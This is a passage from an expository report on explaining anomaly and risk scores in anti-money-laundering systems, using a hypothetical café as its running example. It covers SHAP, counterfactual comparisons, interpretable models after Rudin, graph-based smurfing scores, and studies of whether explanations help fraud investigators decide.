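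### Why the autoencoder expected something else

In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) take the inputs that the autoencoder rebuilt worst and use SHAP to find which other inputs pushed each rebuilt value away from the true one and which pushed it closer. In their invented example, a 30-year-old patient receives a large prescription for painkillers. The autoencoder predicts a much smaller amount because the patient is young, has no illness and received a prescription five days earlier. A recent car accident raises the predicted amount, and it may well be the innocent explanation for the large prescription.

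For Lakeside, this method would show that cash was $21,000 but the autoencoder rebuilt it as $15,000, partly because card takings were low. That is close to the useful statement about the combination, and an investigator could act on it.

Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which some inputs were always the sum of two others, then broke this relationship in 5,000 records. The method identified the correct set of three linked inputs in all but seven of these records, and in all 5,000 with a larger comparison group. This test was easier than Takeishi's because the method had to find the broken relationship but not the input that broke it. Finding the relationship would be enough for Lakeside, since neither figure is wrong by itself.

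They also gave experts at a car manufacturer explanations for 114 unusual warranty claims, which an autoencoder had picked from 15,000. In more than 85% of the claims, the first one to three reasons explained why the claim was unusual. The four experts interviewed afterward said the explanations helped them decide where to look first, especially in complicated claims. The study had no comparison group working without explanations, so it can't show whether the experts made better decisions with them.

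Antwarg and colleagues also replaced the inputs named in the explanation and checked whether the anomaly score fell. On credit card data, replacing them with average values cut the average score by 31%, but replacing randomly chosen inputs cut it by 28%, so the explanation had little advantage. On network attack data, replacing the named inputs raised the score from 0.0005 to 0.0006, although the researchers write that it fell on both datasets. The café example shows how an average value can raise the score. If the bank replaces only the busy café's card takings with the average, the café's D² rises from 2.4 to 11.8, because high cash takings no longer go with high card takings.

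Takeishi also objects that the version of SHAP they used assumes the inputs are independent. That is a serious weakness when explaining an anomaly like Lakeside's, which exists only because cash and card takings normally move together.

### Tests on odd combinations

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) tested explanations on cases much like Lakeside, using synthetic data with 50 to 200 inputs. Some planted anomalies had extreme values in three or six inputs. Others had values that were nearly normal individually but broke the usual correlation. The figures below estimate how often an explanation ranks a responsible input above an irrelevant one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

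| Method | Extreme values | Odd combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Diop's method, better version | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Isolation forest, using its own cuts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Diop's detector measures customers along many directions, each a weighted mix of inputs, and flags those who stand out in at least one. That direction then serves as the explanation. Lakeside stands out on cash minus card takings, both measured in standard deviations, where the café is 6.7 standard deviations from the average. The result of 0.68 is modest, though, and the advantage over SHAP is small.

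The isolation forest did no better than chance on either kind of anomaly. *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) proposes a different way to explain these forests, which measures how sharply the group around a customer shrinks each time a tree splits the data on a given input. This should work well for a customer with extreme cash deposits. But a split on cash leaves Lakeside among other busy cafés, and only a further split on card takings separates it from them, so which input is rated most important depends on the order of the splits.

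Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026) write in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* that SHAP, LIME or a simple surrogate model can easily explain their isolation forest. Diop's results suggest this is optimistic for odd combinations, though those tests applied SHAP and LIME to Diop's own detector.

### Comparing Lakeside with normal cafés

The bank can show the investigator a normal customer and point out how the flagged one differs, instead of ranking inputs. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) recommends using the nearest real case with the opposite result, because an artificial case may have a combination of figures that no real customer has.

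Suppose the nearest normal café takes $17,000 in cash and $35,000 by card, which gives it a D² of 5. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a method called NICE, which copies values from such a neighbor until the result changes. Copying either figure alone to Lakeside lowers its D² to about 20, still well above the cut-off of 7.4. NICE has to copy both, so the investigator can see that neither figure alone explains the alert.

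The nearest café may not be the most informative one. *PUPAE* (2024), which deals with patterns over time, makes the normal example part of the explanation, as in "this would look like last Monday without the spike at the start". For Lakeside, the choice of example changes what the investigator will suspect:

- Compared with a typical café that has the same cash takings, Lakeside is missing $28,500 in card payments, which may be going to another bank.
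- Compared with a typical café that has the same card takings, Lakeside has $11,400 too much cash, which may not come from customers.

The investigator should see both comparisons, since either one alone favors one story over the other.

Comparing a customer with a whole group depends less on the quirks of any one neighbor. The bank might report that of 200 cafés of similar size, 20 take more than $20,000 a month in cash, and all of those 20 except Lakeside also take at least $40,000 by card. An investigator can check this without understanding the detector, and can repeat it in a report without identifying other customers.

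The bank has to choose the right peer group. If Lakeside is really a market stall, it may look normal among other stalls. *ARES* (2022) found a similar effect with autoencoders, where an error of 0.1 is suspiciously high if similar cases have errors of 0.02 but normal if theirs are 0.06. The bank should therefore tell the investigator how it chose the peers.

### What to do with an unexplained anomaly

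If the investigator can say what is odd about Lakeside but finds no reason for it, the bank may have to report. The American test for filing covers out-of-character activity for which the bank knows of no reasonable explanation, even if it fits no typology. But if nobody can say why the score is high, the problem is with the bank's software, and the score is no reason to suspect the customer.

The investigator should usually start by seeking more information. The obvious step is to ask Lakeside whether another company now handles its card payments and to request a statement from that company. The bank can ask this without revealing a report, but it can't use such questions to put off a decision indefinitely.

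Watching the account makes sense when the anomaly is small or recent. One month of low card takings is weak evidence, and a second month may settle it. The investigator should set a date for the next review and write down what would change the decision, such as card takings that stay below $30,000. But if the facts already meet the test for suspicion, the bank has to report them, even if it keeps watching the account.

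The bank would be right to close the alert if the card company's statement accounts for the missing payments. Closing it is also reasonable if a proper review finds nothing odd in the customer's behavior and nobody can trace the score to anything specific. The bank should still tell its developers, because several such alerts may have a common cause, such as a faulty input. The bank would be wrong to close Lakeside's alert only because the mismatch fits no typology on its list, since a new laundering method wouldn't fit one either.

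The bank can also report the facts alone, without mentioning the detector or guessing at the crime. Suppose the mismatch lasts six months and the owner refuses to discuss it. The report could give the monthly cash and card takings, the comparison with the 19 other cafés, and the owner's refusal. Under the English test, too, these facts could support a suspicion, but vague unease about a high score could not.

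Dutch banks currently report "unusual" activity, but they don't report every anomaly. Their investigators first ask whether the behavior is plausible, and report it only if they can't reasonably rule out money laundering or terrorist financing. In July 2027, EU rules will change the reports from "unusual" to "suspicious" activity, and the Dutch Banking Association says its methods apply equally to both.

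### Do these detectors find what rules miss?

The main argument for unsupervised detectors is that criminals change their methods, and banks can't write a rule or collect examples for a method that nobody has noticed. A detector that looks for anything unusual might find it first. The car manufacturer's autoencoder found odd warranty claims that its experts' rules had missed, and Lorenz and colleagues cite a study in which a detector found laundering patterns that a rule-based system had not caught.

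Tariq and colleagues report the most encouraging figures from a bank. They ran an isolation forest on data from Libra Internet Bank, with 385,100 accounts and 600 known anomalies, using inputs that described how money moved through the network around each account. The 1% of accounts with the highest scores included 79% of those with a known alert and 95.5% of those the bank had reported. About one in eight of these 3,851 accounts was a known case, compared with one in 640 of all accounts.

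These results show that laundering can stand out to a detector trained without labels. They are less precise than the published percentages suggest, because those percentages are consistent with a total of only 22 reported accounts, 21 of which were in the top 1%. More importantly, the bank had already found these cases, so the results don't show whether the detector would also find new ones.

Lorenz and colleagues got far worse results on Bitcoin transactions. They tested seven anomaly detectors with the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector flags all illicit transactions and nothing else, and near 0 if it finds hardly any. When each method flagged 5% of transactions, a supervised random forest scored 0.82, the best of the seven detectors 0.11 and the isolation forest 0.00. The illicit transactions were hidden among similar legal ones, so they did not look unusual. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money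 Laundering* (2024) found that an isolation forest ranked illicit transactions worse than chance on the same data, but did much better on synthetic bank data.

The result on synthetic data may overstate how well the method works, because whoever creates the data also decides how unusual the launderers are. The same doubt applies to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, 2026), which reports that an isolation forest found 88% of planted anomalies and that 91% of its alerts were correct. The Bitcoin result may be a poor guide to banks, because a bank knows that Lakeside is a café and can compare it with other cafés, while the Bitcoin data had no such information about customers. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the field, found very few studies that used anomaly detection to flag suspicious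 behavior, and noted that studies of unsupervised methods often contain little evaluation.

A bank can test whether its anomaly detector finds suspicious activity that its other systems miss. It could fully investigate 200 customers who score high on the detector but whom no rule or supervised model has flagged, and count how many investigations lead to a report. It should investigate 200 randomly chosen customers the same way for comparison. If the detector's group produces no more reports than the random one, the bank has little reason to keep the detector running.

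Even a useful detector will produce many alerts with innocent causes, so it suits a small team searching for new methods better than the main alert queue. The Dutch Banking Association suggests trying new features from time to time and limiting the search to customers with substantial transaction volumes. Once the team confirms a new method, the bank should add it to its list of risks and build a rule or a supervised model to detect it. If Lakeside's owner is found to be mixing criminal cash with the takings, the bank can write a rule for cafés with high cash and low card takings, which will provide a reason for the next alert of this kind.

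## Would a model that can be read directly be better?

A rule that flags cafés with high cash and low card takings needs no reason codes, because the rule itself is the reason for the alert. Similarly, an interpretable model's calculation is simple enough to serve as its explanation. Some researchers think important decisions call for such models, and that explaining opaque ones afterwards is a mistake.

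An interpretable model would settle most doubts about whether the reasons a bank gives match the model's calculations. But it might catch fewer launderers, and there seems to be no good public measurement of that loss on real bank data. Its reasons also wouldn't necessarily be useful, because the model could rely on facts that don't help the police.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for interpretable models. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives five reasons not to rely on explanations of opaque ones:

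- Opaque models are often no more accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more, because it exposed errors in the data.
- An explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
- Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A picture of where an image model "looks" can be almost the same for "husky" and "flute".
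- People can't easily combine an opaque score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict new arrests, ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge may not know that.
- Complicated models invite mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers. If staff get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain an error.

Rudin also argues that good interpretable models probably exist in most fields. When many different models are about as accurate as the best one, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers call this group of models the Rashomon set. In one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

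In the café case, the missing fact might be that the owner has invoices for $50,000 of the $131,000 in cash. If the alert came from a rule that flags cash above three times the declared takings, the investigator can see that the remaining $81,000 is still over the $60,000 limit. With only a score of 0.85, the investigator can't tell whether the alert would still stand unless the bank lets them change the figures and run the model again.

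### Replies to Rudin

Whether explanations must be unfaithful depends on what counts as an explanation. Rudin means a second model that imitates the first, called a surrogate. TreeSHAP, which doesn't imitate the model, correctly reports how a score compares with an average, though readers may take it to mean more. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that some methods that examine a model's internal workings pass tests of faithfulness, and that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault.

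Crook and colleagues also object that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. In image recognition and language, simpler methods failed to match neural networks despite decades of work. Even where a simple model exists, finding it may take a long time, so they want developers to compare what each approach achieves with the same time and staff. Most bank data are closer to Rudin's favorable case, because the inputs are amounts, dates and account details. Long sequences of transactions and networks of accounts are probably exceptions.

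Another reply is that accuracy matters more than explanation. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes this view in medicine, where doctors use drugs that work in trials even if nobody knows how they work. Grote answers that a model's accuracy carries over to new settings less reliably than a drug's effect. The argument for accuracy is even weaker in monitoring, because banks rarely learn which customers laundered money and so have no equivalent of a drug trial.

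A bank might also worry that launderers could evade a simple model. Rudin argues that a well-designed score is hard to cheat, since the way to raise a credit score should be to become a better borrower. That argument doesn't apply to laundering, because someone who switches to deposits of $4,000 is still laundering money. But the bank has to show its model only to staff and examiners, not to customers. The model could still leak, and a list of five rules is easier to leak than a forest of decision trees.

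### What the investigator would see

The main candidates would give quite different accounts of the café's alert. The points, rules and values here are invented.

| Model | What the investigator sees | Where it stops being readable |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Money leaves quickly, 3 points; cash deposits just under $10,000, 2; cash far above declared takings, 2; account under 90 days old, 1. Total 8, alert at 6 | After about ten lines, or when several lines measure the same thing |
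| Short rule list | At least 80% of the cash left within 48 hours, and there were five or more deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 | When an alert comes from a late rule, which applies only if all earlier rules failed |
| Additive model | Starting value −3.9; deposits +0.9; quick outflow +2.2; both together +2.5. Total 1.7, a score of 0.85 | When it has hundreds of curves, or jagged ones |
| Tree with monotonic constraints | Does money leave quickly? Yes. Cash deposits just under $10,000? Yes. Score 0.85 | When it has hundreds of end points, or the model adds up many trees |

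A scorecard is the easiest model to check, but it handles combinations badly. In the café's two-input model, accounts with neither pattern score 0.02, those with only the deposits score 0.05 and those with only the quick outflow score 0.15. The deposits multiply the odds by about 2.6 and the outflow by about 8.6. A scorecard that matched these scores and added the two effects in log-odds would give the café 0.31 instead of 0.85, which is too low for an alert. The bank can fix this by adding a line for accounts that show both patterns. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a method that builds such lines automatically by turning small decision trees into inputs for a logistic regression, the usual calculation behind a scorecard.

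Rule lists handle combinations well, but developers have to adapt the training to rare crimes. The method behind the Florida rules balances errors against length, as developers do when they build a surrogate. Suppose each rule must cut the share of misclassified customers by at least one percentage point. If 500 of 100,000 customers are suspicious, an empty list that never raises an alert misclassifies only 0.5% of all customers, so no rule could meet the requirement. The bank would have to set the requirement far lower or count a missed launderer as much worse than a false alert.

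A bank can also let each rule raise an alert independently. Rudin points out that such a model could have hundreds of rules and still give a short reason for each decision, because one matching rule is enough. Banks' rule scenarios already work this way, except that people chose the conditions. Conditions learned from data need more scrutiny. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a model built from such rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias or measurement faults and says experts should check them before anyone treats them as diagnostic.

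The best-known additive model is the explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, first released at Microsoft. It learns one curve for each input, plus surfaces for selected pairs:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Training cycles through the curves, improving each in very small steps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) stresses that the terms explain each prediction exactly, because the model computes the score by adding them. The terms still depend on the comparison group, though. The café's terms in the table compare it with an account that has neither pattern. If they compared it with the average customer, the same total of 1.7 would split differently.

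With OCBC's 280 inputs, an additive model would have 280 curves and up to 39,060 surfaces. An investigator who saw only the ten largest terms would miss the rest, as with SHAP. Even one surface can be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) finds that the surfaces from explainable boosting machines are so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. On six general datasets, models that restricted each surface to a bell-shaped hill were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted surfaces.

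However, detecting money mules may take fewer than OCBC's 280 inputs. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the bank gave the model every feature its developers had built, without a separate step to remove redundant ones. A bank that wanted a readable model would start by merging inputs that measure the same behavior over different periods.

A monotonic constraint keeps the score from falling when a chosen input rises and the others stay the same. This holds for every customer, although a model of several hundred trees is still unreadable. If the bank constrains the speed of outgoing money, slower payments could not have raised the café's score, which SHAP credits can't guarantee. The constraint would be wrong for inputs such as OCBC's number of accounts, where very low and very high values both raise the score.

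### What readability costs in accuracy

Outside banking, studies often find that interpretable models perform nearly as well as opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two such studies. In one, covering 16 tasks in drug research, interpretable models were slightly less accurate. The other, in public policy, found no direct trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so the opaque model ranks 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly.

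A difference like this may matter more to a bank than it appears. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and investigators can review about 100 of them. Two models with nearly the same AUC could put quite different customers among those 100. The bank should therefore compare models by the yield of the alerts it can review.

Public tests on laundering and fraud don't settle the matter:

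- *Anti-Money Laundering Machine Learning Pipelines* (2025) looked for high-risk bank clients in competition data, where the largest class made up 97.2% of clients. A single decision tree had an AUC of only 0.592, little better than chance, and the researchers moved on to random forests and XGBoost. One basic tree is a poor test of what interpretable models can do.
- Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2025), in *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection*, used real, anonymized data in which at most 5% of test accounts were fraudulent. A transformer, a neural network that reads the transactions in sequence, did better than models that used summary figures for each customer. Those models included both a logistic regression and XGBoost, so the loss came at least partly from summarizing the data and not from making the model readable.
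- *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (2026) reports a better balance of accuracy and interpretability than other models, but for card fraud, where banks learn the true outcome much more often.
- OCBC's new model had a much higher yield than the rules it replaced, but those were fixed limits on single features. The bank didn't publish a comparison with a scorecard or additive model trained on the same data.

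Rudin proposes that organizations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable models were. A bank could record this in its own validation file even if no rule required it, since it already has the data and the labels.

The transformer also shows that a simple formula isn't enough to make a model readable. Its last step is a logistic regression, but the inputs to that step are unnamed numbers that the neural network produced, so an investigator would learn nothing from a weight of 0.4 on the 37th input.

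### Do networks of accounts need opaque models?

Smurfing is splitting money among many accounts, whose holders pass it on. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, measure how closely the payments around an account resemble this pattern. Their basic score is

score = d₂ − (l₁d₁ + l₃d₃) / (l₁ + l₃)

Here d₂ is the share of possible links that exist between the account's direct contacts and the accounts one step further away. It should be high because smurfs pay the same recipients. The share of possible links among the more distant accounts, d₁, and the share among the direct contacts, d₃, should both be low. The weights l₁ and l₃ depend on the number of possible links of each kind. The score runs from −1 to 1.

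Suppose the café's owner had sent the money to four people instead of wiring it to Oakline Trading. Three of them pay Oakline, two of the four also pay each other, and they have no other contacts. Then d₂ is 3/4, d₃ is 1/6 and l₁ is zero, because Oakline is the only account one step further away. The score is 0.75 − 0.17 = 0.58, and an investigator can check both fractions against the payments.

A readable formula also makes its faults easy to find. If Oakline were the café's only contact and paid two companies that had no dealings with each other, the café would get a perfect score of 1 without splitting any money. Deprez and colleagues deal with such chains by training a decision tree on the scores and on summary figures for neighboring accounts.

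They tested the method on two synthetic datasets from IBM, with about 515,000 and 2.05 million accounts. An account counts as a launderer here if more than 10% of its transactions were laundering. The results below are average precision scores, which are high when the top of the ranking contains mostly launderers. A random ranking would score about the same as the proportion of accounts that are launderers. For the basic score and the tree, the table gives the better of two versions.

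| Target | Share of accounts | Basic score | Tree | Graph network, links only | Graph network, with transaction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All laundering, smaller dataset | 0.445% | 0.56% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 41.7% |
| Smurfing through shared recipients, smaller dataset | 0.036% | 0.04% | 32.4% | 0.8% | 26.5% |
| All laundering, larger dataset | 0.216% | 0.26% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Smurfing through shared recipients, larger dataset | 0.015% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 32.1% |

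The full graph network wins three of the four comparisons easily, but most of its advantage appears only when it also receives facts such as amounts, currencies and the number of banks involved. With links alone, it did worse than the tree on the smaller dataset and almost as badly as the tree on the larger one. A readable model could also use amounts and currencies, but the tree in this test didn't get them. The tree may not have been very readable, since the only stated limit on its size was that each end point had to cover at least ten accounts.

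On other synthetic tests, the graph network scored 64.85% and XGBoost scored 38.46%. This is better evidence that network structure helps, because both models had the same basic inputs. But XGBoost is also opaque, so the results so far support using information about networks more clearly than they support using opaque models.

Both kinds of model are limited because a single bank sees only part of the payments network. In a simulation by Deprez and colleagues, a bank could see on average only 7% of the network around its clients, and the score didn't work reliably. The café's bank can see the wire to Oakline's account in Lisbon, but it normally can't see where Oakline sends the money next.

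### A readable weight is not a reason for suspicion

Suppose a scorecard has a line that adds two points for customers over 70. That line is completely faithful to how the bank calculates the score, but like the age input in OCBC's model, it gives the police no reason to suspect anyone. OCBC's inputs also include the number of police orders the bank has received about a customer, but a line for that input would only show the police that they had already taken an interest in the customer.

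A readable model makes such lines hard to overlook. Managers have to approve "over 70: 2 points" or remove it, whereas an opaque model may spread the effect of age over thousands of branches. They can also test whether the line is necessary by retraining the scorecard without it. If the yield stays the same, the new scorecard is another member of the Rashomon set and is easier to defend.

The bank could separate the remaining lines into conduct and background. Quick wires and repeated cash deposits can go into a report once the investigator has added dates and amounts. The customer's age and the age of the account can help the bank decide whom to review first, but they shouldn't raise an alert without some suspicious conduct.

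### Combining the two

A bank can use an opaque model to find candidates and then require a readable test to confirm them. The café's score of 0.85 would raise an alert only if the account also met a written condition, such as cash above three times the declared takings with most of it leaving within 48 hours. The condition doesn't explain the score, but it is a real part of the decision.

Suppose the opaque model flags 500 customers, 300 of them truly suspicious. If the readable tests confirm 270 of the suspicious customers and 80 of the others, investigators get 350 alerts and the yield rises from 60% to 77%. The bank misses the 30 suspicious customers whose behavior matches none of its written conditions, and some of them may be using the new methods that the bank bought the model to find. A small team should therefore review at least a sample of the unconfirmed candidates.

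The tests must also be hard to pass by accident. If a bank has 40 conditions, and each is true of 3% of innocent customers independently of the others, the chance that an innocent customer meets at least one is

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

The bank could then find a plausible reason for most of the people its model picked, whether or not they had done anything unusual. It can check for this problem by running the same tests on randomly chosen customers. If those customers pass almost as often as the ones the model picked, the tests confirm very little.

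Grote favors a different mixture, in which a neural network contains readable parts. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a particular sparrow. It is about as accurate as the opaque networks it is based on. A version for monitoring payments could show the investigator an earlier case whose payments resembled the café's. The investigator would still have to check whether the cases were similar in how the money moved or in something irrelevant, such as the time of day.

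The bank can also use the opaque model only as a benchmark. If it finds many more suspicious customers than the scorecard, developers can study the ones the scorecard missed for a pattern they can add to it. For the café, that pattern might be cash deposits just under $10,000 followed by quick wires, and the single extra line for it would raise the scorecard's result from 0.31 to 0.85.

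## Do explanations help investigators decide?

Banks show investigators reasons alongside a score, such as a line on a scorecard or a list of SHAP values, in the hope of better or faster decisions. Only tests with people can show whether this works. In the best tests so far, adding reasons to a score did not make decisions measurably more accurate, and in one test it slowed people down, although they felt more confident. The participants were students and fraud investigators, and there seems to be no published trial of reason codes with bank staff who review laundering alerts.

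### Students and SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) used a task that resembles alert review but needs no knowledge of banking. A random forest had predicted from census data that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year, and 102 undergraduates judged whether each prediction was right. For each case, the students saw five facts about the person and the model's score, gave an answer, then answered again after seeing a SHAP explanation. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it.

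A small difference like this can mean that a study had too few answers to detect a larger one. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran a further test, which ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more in either direction. The result is convincing for the cases they used, but there were only ten, and every student saw the same ones.

In another experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school grades based on 13 facts about each pupil. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much effort people reported, but it did change which facts they considered. For one pupil, 2 of 20 written answers mentioned absences when there was no explanation, compared with 11 of 29 when SHAP gave absences a large credit.

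### The same three fraud investigators, tested twice

Professionals might make better use of explanations than students do. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How can I choose an explainer?* with three fraud investigators and real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model, a random forest, had made uncertain predictions about all of these purchases. The investigators first reviewed 200 with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they reviewed 300 for each of three attribution methods, with the six largest credits shown in red or green. The methods were SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is made for tree-based models.

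In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with the same investigators and retailer but made it more like the real job. Fraud made up 15% of the purchases instead of half, matching its actual rate among reviewed purchases. The investigators could also escalate a case to a senior colleague, and they reviewed 500 purchases in each condition. In two placebo conditions, the reasons named either random inputs or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

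| What the investigators saw | Correct, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Correct, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | "Sure" of decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 49% | 12% |
| With score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 49% | 24% |
| Score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 38% | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 41% | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 39% | 36% |
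| Score and random reasons | – | – | 83% | 56 | 39% | Similar to score alone |
| Score and irrelevant reasons | – | – | 81% | 62 | 30% | Similar to score alone |

In the 2021 study, the score made the investigators faster but reduced their accuracy to barely above chance, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 study, the score made them both faster and more accurate, and explanations did not improve accuracy further. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study found a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two studies' results therefore differ more on the effect of the score than on the effect of explanations.

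The more realistic fraud rate also makes accuracy a poor measure. Someone who approved every purchase in 2022 would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the investigators in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated how much revenue the wrong decisions cost. They counted each missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase price, and each legitimate purchase wrongly refused as a loss of 0.8 times the price. By this measure the retailer lost 8.9% of its possible revenue with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the three explanation methods, but these differences were not significant either.

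The share of frauds caught deserves more attention from banks, because a missed fraud is the closest equivalent to a missed launderer. It fell from 49% with the score alone to about 40% with explanations. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the fall could be chance, but the study was also too small to rule out that explanations made investigators miss more fraud.

Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the time for each escalated purchase, so about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations rather than quicker reading. Explanations as a group slowed the investigators significantly compared with the score alone. SHAP was the first explanation they saw and the placebos came last, when they may have learned to skip the reasons. Any ranking of the methods is unreliable because of this order and because there were only three participants.

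### More confidence without better decisions

The fraud investigators said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but their decisions were no better with LIME. They did not act more confidently either, since they escalated about as many purchases as they did without it. They noticed that the placebo reasons were poor and rated the information much lower, but they decided about as well with them.

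In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, 24 professionals compared two explanations of the same suspicious cryptocurrency transactions, one a list of features and the other a written account with expert knowledge and context. They rated the written account higher for trust, usefulness and clarity, and the paper concludes that it provides "audit readiness". But nobody had to decide whether an alert was right, so the ratings can't show whether the written account would have helped with that decision. The statistics are also weaker than the abstract suggests. It gives p < 0.001 for all three ratings, but with 24 people the reported test values for trust correspond to a p of about 0.03.

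People can also underrate explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could use an AI's predictions of default. They undervalued explanations even when the explanations added to what they already knew and improved their decisions. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they also tended to avoid explanations that might reveal that the AI penalized women or non-White borrowers. A bank therefore can't conclude that reason codes are useless just because its staff ignore them.

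### When reasons add something new

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a good account of why results vary, based on a reanalysis of two experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. Explanations improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts, which people do badly on their own. But explanations hardly helped them tell whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained little that people couldn't see for themselves. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect something similar about their fraud investigators, who may have been looking at the same signals as the model.

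This suggests that some reason codes are more useful than others. A code about the café's 14 cash deposits saves the investigator a minute at most, but one about Oakline Trading's link to a suspected account gives the investigator a fact from outside the café's own records. None of the tests with fraud investigators separated these two kinds of reason, so a trial in a bank should test each kind separately.

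### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, define it more strictly, as dropping a correct first judgment in favor of the model's mistake. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations with the model's advice. The model was 98% accurate, which left too few mistakes to study, so they altered some of its input data to produce clear errors.

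The explanations had opposing effects. They made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the outcome. People with those attitudes followed its mistakes more often. But among people with similar levels of trust and similar views of the AI's responsibility, those who found it more transparent followed its mistakes less often. The experiment assigned the explanations at random but measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so some people may have reported trust because they had already followed the advice.

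*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people followed an AI's prediction more often when a neutral written explanation accompanied it. This leads to better decisions when the prediction is right but worse ones when it is wrong, so a test has to count the two cases separately. The invented figures below are for 100 alerts, and the model's advice is correct on 80 of them.

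| | Score only | Score and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct dispositions | 82 | 81 |
| Agreement with the model | 82 | 91 |

The investigators now miss 50% more of the model's mistakes, though overall accuracy hardly changes. A manager who tracks how often they agree with the model would think the explanations were helping.

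A bank could test for this with copies of old alerts whose outcome is well documented. It would give some harmless alerts a high score and some clearly suspicious ones a low score, with believable reasons for each. One group of investigators would see only the score, and a second would see the score and the reasons. The bank would then compare how often each group accepts the wrong advice. A third group, shown neither, would show how often people make the same mistakes unaided. Asking everyone for a first judgment, as Matschak and colleagues did, shows who changed their mind, but committing to an answer may make people more careful than they are at work.

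*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) observed working crime analysts, who often checked an AI's suggestions with their traditional methods rather than following them blindly. Bank investigators with a long queue may have less time for such checks.

### What people in a bank want

Gerlings and Constantiou studied a European bank through 23 interviews between August 2020 and August 2021. They found that different staff wanted different things from an explanation.

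| Who | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Investigators | What about this customer led to the score, in the terms they use at work |
| Planners who hand out alerts | What a low score means, and what share of each scenario's alerts the model closes |
| Developers | How accurate the model is, and whether the incoming data has changed |
| Auditors and regulators | How the process works, and why a particular alert ended as it did |

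A data scientist said the team had an explanation for closed alerts that would satisfy an auditor but "wouldn't be useful for investigators." Another interviewee said investigators had often asked to understand the model better, but that the priority was to reduce the number of alerts. In *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), by contrast, banks named the investigator as the main person who needs an explanation in anti-money-laundering work.

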